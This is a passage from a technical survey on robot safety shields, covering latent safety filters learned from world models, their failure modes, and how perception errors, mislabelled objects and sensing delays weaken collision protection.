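If V is negative, a spill has happened or will happen whatever the robot does. Shield synthesis uses the same backward reasoning, but with a written model instead of a learned one. In a simulated test, V was already negative at step 14, when two blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

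While the robot works, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If V stays above a small positive threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise a learned safety policy takes over.

For the physical test, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs with a bag of Skittles, including 150 in which sweets spilled, and labelled the failures by hand. A policy that had learned from unsafe demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and in 3 of those it lost only one. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which lost one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without the filter.

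A shield computed from a written model comes with a proof that covers everything the model allows, and an engineer can read the model to see what it leaves out. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation of the latent filter has no formal assurance. Even a perfect solution of the equation would protect the robot only in the world as the networks represent it, and all three networks make errors. When they replaced the Skittles with M&M's, which come in a stiffer bag, the filter failed to prevent spills. The robot also needs examples of an accident before it can learn to avoid it, which is acceptable for spilled sweets but not for boiling water spilled near a child.

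Later work describes how such filters fail. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome in an unfamiliar situation. In one example, it predicted that a robot about to enter a forbidden area would jump to a safe place, so the filter did not intervene. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines a different error, in which the network compresses a safe and an unsafe scene into the same latent state, so the filter must accept both or reject both. Among three designs, a separate network trained only on safety labels caused the fewest unnecessary rejections and let the robot reach the most goals.

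The original filter also needs new training for each new rule. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets the user show the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid, and tests this on an arm that sweeps small objects across a table. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) replaces the picture with a phrase such as "avoid the [obstacle]", so far only in simulation. Both methods make rules easier to state, but neither restores the guarantee.

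### Missed, mislabelled and misplaced objects

All these shields depend on the robot's sensors and recognition programs. If the robot is fetching a cup that stands next to a wine glass, for example, the effect of a sensing or recognition error depends on how the shield defines forbidden contact.

| Mistake | Only the task's objects may be touched (CarryOn) | Only one named hazard is protected (Agarwal and Raghunathan) |
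|---|---|---|
| The depth camera does not register the glass | The arm may hit the glass | The arm may hit the glass |
| The program sees the glass but can't identify it | The glass remains an obstacle | The glass has no protection |
| The program confuses the glass with the cup | The arm may hit the glass but can't grasp the cup | The shield protects the cup, and the arm may hit the glass |

Forbidding all contact by default is safer than allowing it by default when the robot can't identify an object. Neither default helps with an object that the camera doesn't register at all. Glass is a common example because depth cameras often measure the surface behind it.

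The vision-language model's naming errors were rare but systematic in Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests. In 6 of 624 episodes, the model chose a plausible but wrong name, and the shield guarded the wrong object throughout the episode. The average collision rate did not change, so only a check of individual episodes revealed the errors.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that a few components of a VLA reliably indicate which object it is about to approach, so the shield doesn't need a separate naming step. The shield reads this signal at every control step and treats everything else in the scene as an obstacle. This is fast enough to follow moving objects, whereas querying a vision-language model at every step would be too slow. But if the VLA reaches for the wrong object, such as the glass instead of the cup, the shield also treats that object as the target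 and permits the contact.

The shield's estimate of an obstacle's position can also be wrong. Agarwal and Raghunathan deliberately shifted the hazard's ellipsoid and found that the shield kept 92 percent of its benefit with a 2.5 cm shift and 73 percent with a 5 cm shift. When the hazard moved 5 cm but the estimate did not, only 28 percent remained. The tracker's typical error on moving hazards was almost 5 cm.

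Better perception would not remove every collision. In the tests where the hazard moved 30 cm, the arm disturbed it in 22.4 percent of episodes with estimated positions and 18.4 percent with exact positions. The remaining collisions must have other causes, such as unguarded parts of the arm or the weak fallback.

Even a correct position may be out of date by the time the shield uses it. CarryOn takes an average of 171 milliseconds to process images and 21 milliseconds to check the movements. In 171 milliseconds, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 27 cm, about four times the shield's threshold. The shield can't make up for this delay because it predicts the motion of the gripper and the carried object but not that of the obstacles.

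### Including sensing errors in the decision

The simplest method is a fixed margin, such as the one in the serving robot's separation distance or the 1.51 cm in CarryOn's threshold. It works if the error never exceeds the margin.

A control barrier function can account for a known limit on measurement error. In the feeding-arm example, the hand was 0.1 m beyond the margin, and with α = 2 the arm could approach at 0.2 m/s. If the measured distance may be wrong by up to 3 cm, the shield should use 0.07 m instead, which allows only 0.14 m/s. Agarwal and Raghunathan suggest adding such error limits to strengthen their shield but have not yet done so. *VLPSA*'s guarantee requires the estimated obstacles to enclose the real ones completely, which the perception system has to ensure.

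Other methods adjust their caution while the robot works, as CORE does with its counts of safe and unsafe floor observations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies a similar idea to latent safety filters. After each step, the method compares the state the world model predicted with the state the camera shows. It calculates a radius from the recent errors and uses the lowest value of V among all states within that radius of the prediction. If the predictions get worse, the radius grows and the filter intervenes earlier.

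This method's statistical guarantee covers only how often the true state lies within the radius. It doesn't guarantee that V is correct there, so a filter that has never learned to recognise a spill will miss it at any radius. For this reason, the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* treats formal, statistical and measured evidence as different kinds of support. It lists interventions triggered by uncertainty among the immature parts of the field.

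An error limit also applies only to objects that the robot has detected. To guard against undetected objects, the designer can treat space outside the cameras' view so far, such as the area behind a cereal box, as occupied and have the robot look there before it reaches in. This takes time and blocks some harmless movements. It doesn't help with a wine glass that the depth camera fails to register, because the robot records that space as empty. The last protection in that case is to limit the contact force, which may prevent injury to a person's fingers but probably won't keep the glass from breaking.
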